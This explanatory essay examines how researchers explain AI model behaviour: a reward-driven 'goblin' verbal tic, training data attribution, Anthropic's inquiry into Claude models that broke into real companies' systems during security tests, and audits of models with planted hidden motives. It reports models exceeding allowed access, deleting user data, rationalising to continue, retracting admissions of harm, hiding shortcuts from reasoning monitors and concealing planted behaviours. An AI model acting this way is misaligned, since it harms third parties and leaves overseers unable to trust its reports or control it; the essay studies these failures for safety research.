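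It has to be the right kind of change. Railton's barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand won't bring one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for the difference between seeing a value and setting it:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low needle}) > P(\text{storm}), \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low needle})) = P(\text{storm})$$

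Woodward later set out conditions for a proper intervention to test whether X causes Y. The experimenter must take complete control of X, overriding whatever normally determines it. The experimenter's action must not affect Y except through X. A drug trial breaks this condition if patients recover because taking a pill encourages them, regardless of what it contains. The action also must not be a response to something else that affects Y, and it must not change Y's other causes.

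By this standard, the 66.7% is only an observation. Users chose the chatbot's personality, and people who like a nerdy one may also talk more about fantasy games. Retiring the personality was closer to an intervention. If the users' interests had been responsible, the goblin mentions would have continued under the other personalities. If the prompt was responsible, and former Nerdy users now got goblins at the ordinary rate, mentions should have fallen by about two thirds. OpenAI reports a drop in GPT-5.4's mentions and attributes it to the retirement. This is good evidence about the prompt but weak evidence about the reward, because removing a prompt doesn't undo the reward's effect on the weights.

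The audit concerns the reward, and because it compared answers to the same task, differences in what users ask about can't explain the result. However, answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways too. Perhaps the reward favored playfulness, and answers with goblins scored higher only because they were more playful. OpenAI could easily check this by replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in the same answers and scoring them again. The distinction hardly matters for explaining how goblins spread, since reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring answer more probable. It matters more for preventing the next verbal tic, because a reward for playfulness could just as easily encourage some other word.

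The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training to everything else is correlational. OpenAI varied the prompt when it tracked the two rates, but not the reward. Another reward, or a batch of playful training data, could have raised both rates together. PC Gamer's figures are also hard to reconcile with the two rates rising by nearly the same proportion, since mentions increased about 40-fold with Nerdy and less than fourfold with Friendly. Both results may be right, because samples taken during training differ from answers to real users, but the difference still needs an explanation.

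The feedback loop is plausible for similar reasons, but it also lacks a direct test. GPT-5.5 could have learned from the goblins in its training examples, but their presence doesn't show how many goblins the model would have produced without them. Comparisons with later models can't answer this either, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, and successive models differ in many other ways.

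OpenAI could have separated these possibilities by training four versions of a small model, each with several random seeds: one with both the reward and the recycled creature examples, one with only the reward, one with only the examples, and one with neither. The results would show whether the reward is enough to produce goblin metaphors outside the Nerdy prompt, and how much the examples add. OpenAI describes no such experiment. Its explanation is probably right in outline, because the reward, the timing and the concentration in Nerdy responses are all consistent with it, but how much the reward and the examples each contributed is unknown.

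*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this kind of experiment to identify which part of a reward passes a trait to a model. It trained models on the scores of a judge, another model with a trait such as a preference for one animal over another, and found that the trait could pass to the trained model. It then removed only the part of the reward that depended on which judge gave it. That part made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward. Without it, in both cases tested, the model still learned the format of the task but no longer picked up the trait. Removing that part is an intervention in Woodward's sense.

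The same experiments show the risk of relying on one comparison. In another case, the researchers reworded the sentence that described a judge's preference and kept everything else the same, including the seeds. An effect that appeared with the original wording was absent with two others.

### Why goblins, and how they spread

Even a perfect retraining experiment would not explain why the creatures were goblins. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something that a model already writes occasionally, so the model must have mentioned goblins before this training. Those mentions may have come from the way programmers write. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that engineers have long blamed mysterious faults on gremlins, and that an early manual for the Unix operating system described a gnome collecting the characters that a user types. But programmers have many other jokes, and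 to find out why the model came to use this one so often, researchers would need to know what the model represents when it writes "goblin" and what else activates the same features.

ChatGPT's personalities are different prompts for the same network, so training under the Nerdy prompt changes weights that every other personality also uses. This explains how the goblin metaphors could spread to other personalities, but not why they did, since a network can also learn to behave differently under different prompts.

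*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found a regularity in such spreading. When researchers trained models to give unsafe medical advice, the models also began to give unsafe advice about home repairs. The rates in the two subjects approximately followed the relation

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{repairs}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{medical}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers fit to the data. If $a$ is −1 and $b$ is 1, for example, a rate of 50% in medical advice goes with 16% in home repairs, and 84% goes with 50%.

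When the researchers trained the whole network, adjusting the training settings generally could not limit the spread without also limiting what the model learned about the original subject. When they trained only the later layers, a model could learn the behaviour in medical advice without carrying it over to home repairs. How far a habit spreads therefore depends partly on where in the network the learning takes place, which OpenAI's account does not cover for the goblin metaphors.

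Resemblance between prompts may matter too. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to confine risky behaviour to prompts that contain an invented word, but prompts that merely resembled those used in training could also produce the behaviour. Even a negated version of the training prompt often did, though the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds. This fits the large rise with Quirky and the fall with Professional. It may also help explain why the goblins were so noticeable in Codex, which OpenAI calls quite nerdy.

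OpenAI could test this idea by measuring how often goblin metaphors appear under many prompts that resemble the Nerdy prompt to different degrees. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) uses this kind of design. It takes behaviour that a model learned under one system prompt and measures it under that prompt, under no system prompt, and under several other prompts, including one that forbids the behaviour.

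### Estimating the influence of training examples

OpenAI searched its data for particular words, which works only if you already know what to look for. An example full of whimsical metaphors might encourage a model to mention goblins without containing the word, and a word filter would miss it. Training data attribution is a more general way to connect a model's behaviour to its data. It addresses one of Woodward's what-if questions: how would a measurement, such as the share of answers with goblins, have changed if an example had been missing from the training data?

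Retraining a large model once for every example is out of the question, so researchers estimate the answer. A popular estimate, the influence function, comes from statistics. Suppose that training finds the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $N$ examples. Taking out example $k$ changes them by roughly

$$\theta_{\text{without } k} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{N}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k(\theta)$$

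Here $\nabla \ell_k$ is the gradient of the loss on example $k$, which gives the direction and strength of that example's pull on the weights. $H$ is the curvature of the average loss. Multiplying by its inverse is like dividing by the curvature, so removing the same pull moves the weights further where the loss is flatter. Multiplying the result by the slope of the measurement with respect to each weight gives the estimated change in the measurement, for example in how often the model mentions goblins.

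The toy network from the beginning has two training examples: input 2 with answer 6, and input 1 with answer 1. The average squared error is lowest at a weight of 2.6, where its curvature is 5. The slope of the second example's error there is 2 × (2.6 − 1) = 3.2. Removing that example should therefore change the weight by 3.2/(2 × 5) = 0.32, to 2.92. Retraining on the remaining example would give 3, so the estimate is good. Removing the first example instead gives an estimate of 2.28, while retraining would give 1. This estimate fails because the first example supplied most of the curvature. A single example rarely supplies so much of it in a large dataset.

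For a real network, the number of entries in $H$ is the square of the number of weights, so researchers have to approximate $H$. Grosse and others (2023) nevertheless used influence functions to study how language models with up to 52 billion weights generalise.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it, which is unrealistic for neural networks. A second method, unrolled differentiation, avoids this assumption by following one training run step by step. For a network with one weight and one example per step, the estimated effect $r$ of leaving an example out changes as follows:

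$$r^{(n+1)} = (1 - \epsilon \lambda_n)\, r^{(n)} + \epsilon\, g_n$$

where $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, $\lambda_n$ is the curvature of the loss on the current example, and $g_n$ is the slope of the loss on the example in question if it comes up at that step, and zero otherwise. Each step carries forward the effect so far and adds to it whenever the example appears. This tends to be more accurate than influence functions, but it costs more.

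### When the seed changes the answer

Søgaard considers such methods generally unreliable because an example's influence depends on the starting weights and the order of the data. For instance, in the first two steps of the toy network's training, leaving out the second example changes the weight by 0.08 if that example comes last, but has no effect if that example comes first.

With the seed and the arithmetic fixed, unrolled differentiation estimates how a training example affected one particular run. Søgaard's objection shows that we can't assume the example will have the same effect in the next run. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to know what to remove from its data before it trains another model.

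Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, respond by changing the question. A training run, in their view, draws one model at random from all those that the recipe could have produced, and the data determine how probable each of these models is. Attribution should therefore predict how the whole distribution shifts when an example is missing. They define the distributional influence of an example $z_k$ as

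$$\text{DistInf}(z_k) = \Delta\left(m_{D} \,\|\, m_{D \setminus z_k}\right)$$

where $m_D$ is the distribution of a measurement over runs with the full dataset, $m_{D \setminus z_k}$ is the distribution without the example, and $\Delta$ is some measure of the difference. It can be the difference in the averages, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the results in one distribution to turn it into the other.

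Removing training examples can change how much the results vary between runs, even if the average stays the same. Suppose that every run with a certain set of examples gives a model that mentions goblins in 1% of its answers. Without those examples, half the runs give 0% and the other half 2%. The average is still 1%, but the developer can no longer predict the result of a single run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found real cases of this kind. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another had only a modest effect on the average but made the predictions much more variable between runs. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they identified examples whose removal would reduce the variance with little effect on the average, and confirmed this by retraining.

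To make such predictions without retraining, the researchers train models with various seeds on the full data, shift each model by its own estimated response to the removal, and use the shifted models in place of retrained ones. In a task about the strength of concrete, the shifted models were closer than the original models to models that the researchers had retrained.

Influence functions also have a stronger theoretical basis under the new question. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function as training continues, except in directions where the loss is flat. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a single lowest point. In the concrete task, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 90% late in training.

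It also suggests a different reading of earlier failures. Researchers had found that influence functions could not predict what happens when they remove one example and retrain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the test was too noisy to tell. If removing something changes the average by $d$, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then the number of runs needed with it, and again without it, for the difference to be twice its standard error is

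$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

Suppose the share of answers that mention goblins has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between training runs, and removing a single example lowers the share by 0.001 points on average. Detecting that effect would take 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. If removing a reward lowers the share by 0.1 points, eight runs with the reward and eight without it are enough. The controlled experiment on OpenAI's reward might therefore be practical with small models, even though nobody could test the examples one by one.

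I find this reply convincing for anyone choosing data for future models. It is less useful to someone who wants to know why GPT-5.4 in particular turned out as it did, since one finished model is a single draw from the distribution. The experiments also used small networks, and estimating a distribution still requires several training runs, which would be very expensive for a model like GPT-5.4.

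The goblin metaphors are also hard to trace because the models wrote some of their own training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with learners whose behaviour affects what they learn from next. If one rewarded goblin metaphor were removed from training, a model might write slightly different answers, receive different rewards and leave different examples for later training. A method that holds the recorded data fixed would miss these effects. To include them, OpenAI would have to let the altered model generate new data and then train on it. For GPT-5.5, this might mean going back to the training of an earlier model.

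## Anthropic's inquiry into Claude's intrusions during security tests

The goblin metaphors recurred across many answers, but Anthropic has had to explain single acts. In 2026 it discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests, although the models had been told they had no internet access.

In each test, the model had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's computer. These exercises measure hacking ability, so the models ran without their usual safeguards. An outside firm had built the tests, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet. The instructions did not list which systems the models could attack. Anthropic describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published in September 2026:

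| Model | What it did | What it wrote about the systems it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful code in a public software library, then entered the database of a company that had installed it | They belonged to a simulated internet |
| An internal research model | Lost its target when a test machine shut down, then broke into an unrelated system | They belonged to a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
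| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and copied and deleted user data | They were real but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Disabled its own target by accident, tried in vain to give up, then entered an outsider's machine | They were part of the exercise |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, bringing the total to seven runs, each about 10 to 34 hours long. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did, and found no other case as serious. Seven runs of four models are too few for a useful statistical account, and nobody has a full mechanistic account of models this large. Anthropic instead explained the intrusions by what the models believed and what they were trying to do.

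Anthropic first saw the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It published this view in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, before it had found the Opus 4.6 case. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also attributed the incidents to two faults in the models. The September assessment calls these *biased reasoning*, which means reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and *recklessness*. Anthropic now thinks it was wrong to make strong claims about what Claude believed just because Claude had said so.

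### Explaining an act without knowing the mechanism

If a woman takes an umbrella on a dry morning, we suppose that she expects rain and wants to stay dry, without needing to know anything about her brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance* that this method works for any system whose behaviour it predicts. Someone playing chess against a computer can't calculate what its circuits will do, but can assume that it wants to win, work out its best move and expect it to play that move. Dennett held that having beliefs consists in being reliably predictable in this way.

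On this view, Anthropic could investigate what Mythos 5 believed without knowing the model's mechanism, as long as different answers led to different predictions. If the model attacked real systems only because it mistook them for simulated ones, it should hold back when it recognizes that they are real. If it was determined to finish the task and called the systems simulated only to justify attacking them, better evidence should change its statements more than its actions.

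Dennett's method starts with the beliefs a system ought to have, given what it has seen. Stephen Stich objected in 1981 that people often reason badly, and that a method which assumes they are rational can't describe how they do so. This makes the method hard to use for diagnosing biased reasoning. Mythos 5 had seen plenty of evidence that the internet was real, so a strict follower of the method would credit it with that belief, whatever it wrote.

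In the same year, Ned Block argued against the idea that behaviour is all that counts. He imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table of sensible ones. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block thought the machine would obviously have no intelligence of its own. If he is right, whether Mythos 5 really believed in the simulation depends on what was going on inside it, and testing from outside could not settle the question. Dennett accepted that two different sets of beliefs might predict someone's behaviour equally well, and thought there was then no further fact about which was correct.

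Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, but they could still find out which facts affected its behaviour.

### What the models wrote, and how they answered questions

Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that one website's defences looked like those of the real internet. It then wrote that publishing its code on the real site would be unacceptable, decided that the site was probably simulated, and carried on.

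To test whether Mythos 5 could tell that the systems were real, the investigators showed fresh copies of it the results it had received during the run, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the run itself, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. It was therefore able to recognise the evidence, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because the copies were answering a direct question, while the original was busy with a task and had instructions that ruled out internet access.

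Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should need more persuading, but not endless persuading. If the observations $e_i$ are independent, Bayes' rule gives the odds as

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{simulated} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(e_i \mid \text{real})}{P(e_i \mid \text{simulated})}$$

Suppose the instructions justify odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each observation is only twice as probable on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten observations the odds are about even, and after 20 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet. Twenty is a small number compared with the nearly 1,900 actions Mythos 5 took.

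The investigators paused the record at many points and asked Claude whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after Claude committed to publishing the code, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the code, that share had fallen close to zero. It rose back to about 30% near the end, after software had condensed the long record for the second time, so the record itself may have partly caused the low figures.

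A model can also keep its conclusion by assuming a more elaborate simulation. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. A perfect replica would produce the same observations as the real internet, so each ratio in the formula would be 1 and no evidence could count against the replica. The mistake in that case was treating such a replica as plausible to begin with, since hardly anyone would copy the entire internet for an exercise.

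Mythos 5's answers also depended on who would read them. It normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but this rose to 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note. When it admitted a small chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7% of the time. These answers can't all be honest reports of a belief, but Anthropic found no sign in the written reasoning that the model knew it was misleading anyone.

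The internal research model admitted bias more readily. It agreed at least in part every time the investigators suggested it had been biased, and in 28% of answers it changed its verdict to "real".

### Changing the facts and running it again

The investigators could also do something that is impossible with a human suspect. They took the record up to a chosen moment, edited it, and let the model continue from there many times over. This comes close to the interventions that Woodward requires. The main results were:

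| Model | Change to the record | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet is real | It said the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system is real | It never published by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
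| Opus 4.7 | Proof that the company has existed for years | It went on engaging the company's systems in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | It did so in 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An explicit ban in its instructions | It never did so |
| Internal research model | An invented name in place of the real company's | It never stopped, compared with 5.5% before |
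| Internal research model | A sentence in its own reasoning that the company is real | It always stopped |

For Opus 4.7, these results rule out the July explanation. The model knew that the company was real, and more proof did not change what it did. Its behavior depended on whether it thought it had permission. It almost never raised that question itself, but when the investigators asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

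Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Evidence that its surroundings were real changed what it wrote but hardly changed what it did, which counts against a sincere mistake as the whole explanation. Yet it did stop when told outright that they were real. Its belief that they were simulated therefore seems to have mattered, but only as a justification for going ahead while it could still call them simulated. Acting on such a belief despite evidence that it is probably false isn't an innocent mistake.

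Another possibility is that the model kept attacking largely because its record was full of attacks. A language model is more likely to continue an activity when its record already contains a lot of it. When the investigators reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40%. Anthropic suspects that this tendency also contributed to the biased reasoning. The tendency also makes the other reruns harder to interpret, because each started from a record that already contained the model's earlier conduct.

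Anthropic found no evidence that the models had any goal other than finishing the task, or that they tried to hide what they had done or work with other copies. The investigators also gave the internal research model a way to abandon the exercise without penalty, and it always did so within four turns when its target had just gone down. The Opus 4.6 version tried to give up eight times during its actual run. A model seeking access for its own sake would have had reason to stay. Anthropic has examined the Opus 4.6 incident less closely than the others, and it has agreed to an outside investigation of all four by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

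The internal research model's decision to stop depended a good deal on chance. When the investigators restarted it from the moment it recognised the company, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the company's name was invented, so recognising a real name made stopping possible, but this doesn't explain why it stopped in the original run and continued in most of the reruns. Those runs had the same weights and record, and differed only in the random choice of words. If each group of ten turns gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 turns about 43% of the time. If whatever kept it going at one point also kept it going at the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

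### Newer models and the role of training

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These figures are hard to interpret because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and because a model that decided it was in a simulation was right in this exercise.

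The newer models may behave better because they have better values or because they are better at noticing tests. The same question arose over a separate incident in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' better behaviour. Researchers could investigate this by suppressing a model's internal sign that it recognises a test, as Anthropic had done with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

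Some experimental evidence suggests that training affects biased reasoning. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and gave it more tasks that reward a model for respecting limits, for example by accepting failure when a task is impossible. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the copy's average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The finished Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the final training run, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

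OpenAI's account of the goblins lacked this sort of comparison. The comparison shows how to reduce the tendency, but not where it came from. One possible cause is that many training tasks take place on mock websites, where "this is only a simulation" is true. Mythos 5 used that claim to excuse bad conduct in about 0.025% of its training episodes. But the rate fell during training, so training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded the excuse. Anthropic reports no single root cause.

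### How far to trust written reasoning

Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about the reruns and the readings of internal activity. This ranking is surprising, since the July explanation, which the company later gave up, came from the written reasoning. A written reason can also be wrong without any motive to mislead. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one when it had added two numbers by another method.

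Still, the reasoning is often frank. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for cases in which the model argued its way around a rule. In the largest group, 42% of the cases, the model reasoned that the tests would not check, which is unlikely to have been written to make a good impression. The model seems to record many of its considerations, including discreditable ones, so the text is valuable evidence even where its conclusions are unreliable.

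The harder problem is that a model's written reasoning can persuade its readers. Anthropic uses a language model to check its models' transcripts for dangerous conduct. On the Mythos 5 transcript, this monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. By contrast, the monitor flagged the internal research model's transcript only because that model had written about the harm it caused.

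Training can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026 (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

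Of every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 were silent and 888 were open. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silent and 801 open. Someone who counted only the open ones would see a fall of 10% and might think the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

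The run shows that the relation between reasoning and conduct depends on training, though it doesn't show that something similar happened to Mythos 5. Investigators therefore can't assume that what they learned about one model's reasoning holds for the next. Lindsey notes that OpenAI has found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes preparations for losing reasoning as a source of evidence altogether. If that happens, the team expects to rely next on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if a model is trying to get around them.

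### Turning internal activity into text

Because a model's words may not reflect what it is doing, Anthropic's investigators used two tools to examine the internal activity that produces them. A *natural language autoencoder* turns the numbers inside the model at one moment into a paragraph of English. Anthropic describes the method as training Claude to translate its thoughts into readable text. The *template lens* scores a single word by how closely the model's internal activity resembles the average activity just before that word in ordinary text.

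Researchers can use either tool without knowing the circuit that produced the activity. The tools are meant to identify what the model represents, but not how it computes with those representations, so they fall between a mechanistic account and a behavioural one. In principle, they could help with Block's objection, because researchers can use them to look for a belief inside the system instead of inferring one from behaviour.

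In Mythos 5's run, the written reasoning for 234 actions described the surroundings as simulated. For 44 of these actions (19%), the translated activity indicated that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt. The template lens found signs of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the surroundings simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in comparable text. Anthropic regards these results as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

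This evidence does seem weak. A natural language autoencoder is itself a trained model and can make things up, so someone has to check its sentences. We can't tell how much of the 19% is error without knowing how often it would output "real" for a model in an actual simulation. In 4% of the follow-up answers that described the model's actions as harmless, the translations described the model as building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument that would let it continue, so the phrase may only describe the visible text.

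The investigators compared two groups of answers from the internal research model. They found signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but carried on anyway, and in none of those in which it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. However, of the 225 answers in which the model rejected attacking real targets, there were only 15 in which it did not carry on. If those 15 were the comparison group, a tool that flagged answers in both groups at the same 5% rate would still find nothing in them about half the time.

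A stronger test would be to change the internal activity and see whether the behavior changes, as Anthropic did when it replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of Texas with one of California. If someone strengthened Mythos 5's representation of a real internet and it stopped attacking, that would be much better evidence that the representation influenced its behavior. Anthropic describes no such test for these incidents, so its readings suggest what the model may have represented but don't show that this affected what it did.

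Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a related lens. The original lens finds the concepts a model represents by averaging how internal activity affects the model's output over many positions in text, but some positions add so much noise that they spoil the average. The new version groups similar activity together and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

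Anthropic already uses translations of internal activity in some of the monitors it runs on its models, but Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An investigator can treat a doubtful reading as a lead and spend a week checking it against reruns, but there is no time for that when a monitor has to stop an intrusion. A monitor that wrongly reported hidden doubts in even 1% of harmless actions would also raise about 19 false alarms in a run as long as Mythos 5's.

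## Audits of models with a planted hidden behaviour

Anthropic's investigators could not confirm whether Claude Mythos 5 really had the doubts that their tools seemed to detect. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can count how often each method finds it. They can also compare black-box auditors, who work only from inputs and outputs, with white-box auditors, who can also examine the model's internals. This comparison is the most direct measurement available of how much auditors miss when they can't examine the internals.

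### One motive behind many habits

Marks and others (2025) turned the idea into a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had trained to please reward models, which are systems that score a model's answers during training, and to keep this motive secret. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor could easily notice these habits without suspecting that they had a common cause.

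*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the planted motive. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, in which teams identified the motive from the sparse autoencoder features that were active in the model.

Four teams are too few to show which tools mattered, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic therefore gave the game to an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the motive only 13% of the time and tended to stick with its early ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Some of that gain may come from having more attempts. If each attempt has a 13% chance of success, four independent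 attempts will include at least one success 43% of the time, although someone still has to pick out the right answer.

The most useful tools in this game were interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning. The search gives an auditor part of the model's training history, which outsiders seldom have. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that agents that could read translations of the model's internal activity did better than the comparison agents, and could succeed even without the training data. This evidence that looking inside a model helps comes from one model with one hidden behaviour, and Anthropic developed and tested its first agent on the same game.

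### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of targets by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many answers. Others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one assistant gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

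The researchers planted each behaviour in four models. They trained two on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, and the other two on 40,000 invented documents reporting that tests of the assistant had revealed the behaviour. At first the models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again not to. The milder version of this training used answers that did not disclose the behaviour, paired with questions that had previously led the models to disclose it. The stricter version also included the earlier disclosures, marked as examples to avoid, and this made the models less likely to reveal the behaviour.

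The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 attempts per set.

Three of the black-box tools work because a chatbot is a text predictor underneath. With *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first words of the target's answer and lets the target continue. With *user sampling*, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. With *text completion*, the target continues text outside any conversation. A fourth tool, Petri, holds many probing conversations with the target and passes summaries of the 50 most suspicious ones to the agent.

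| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

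The three best tools were all black-box. They did better than ordinary chat only when a second model, rather than the agent, wrote the prompts. In two thirds of the attempts where the agent could use text completion, it never did.

Five white-box tools were used. Two steered the model by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity to make it more honest or more willing to confess. The third was the sparse autoencoder. The fourth, the *logit lens*, treats the activity in a middle layer as if it were the final output and shows which words it would make most likely. The fifth, an *activation oracle*, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

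On average, these five raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same secrecy training. On models with the stricter secrecy training, they did worse than ordinary chat, by 3.5 points on the document-trained models and 3.8 points on the conversation-trained ones.

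The black-box tools' lead also varied across the four groups of models. Text completion found the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts on document-trained models, which were trained on this sort of text. Its average over all four groups was 58%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on models trained on conversations. On the conversation-trained models that also had the stricter secrecy training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of the four groups is most like a future model with a real hidden behaviour.

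### What the comparison measures

These figures measure how well one agent used each tool, not how much information a model contains. In models that faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was an excellent clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made the audits less successful because the steered models produced false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating.

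Black-box evidence could mislead in the same way. When the target was a model that gives in to users who are wrong, the agent found the behaviour in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri's summaries, compared with 17 with ordinary chat. But when the target was a model that withholds information to protect animals, the agent found the behaviour in only 37 attempts with the summaries, compared with 60 with ordinary chat. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. A stronger agent might make better use of both kinds of tool, so the ranking could change.

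The task also suits black-box methods, because an agent passes by naming what the model does and can do this without learning anything about the mechanism.

*Black-box* is also a broad term here, covering techniques such as writing the start of the model's answer or making it produce the user's next message. Ordinary chatbot users often can't do either. Someone limited to ordinary conversation has the same access as the agent that succeeded 35.5% of the time, and many people would be less persistent than that agent.

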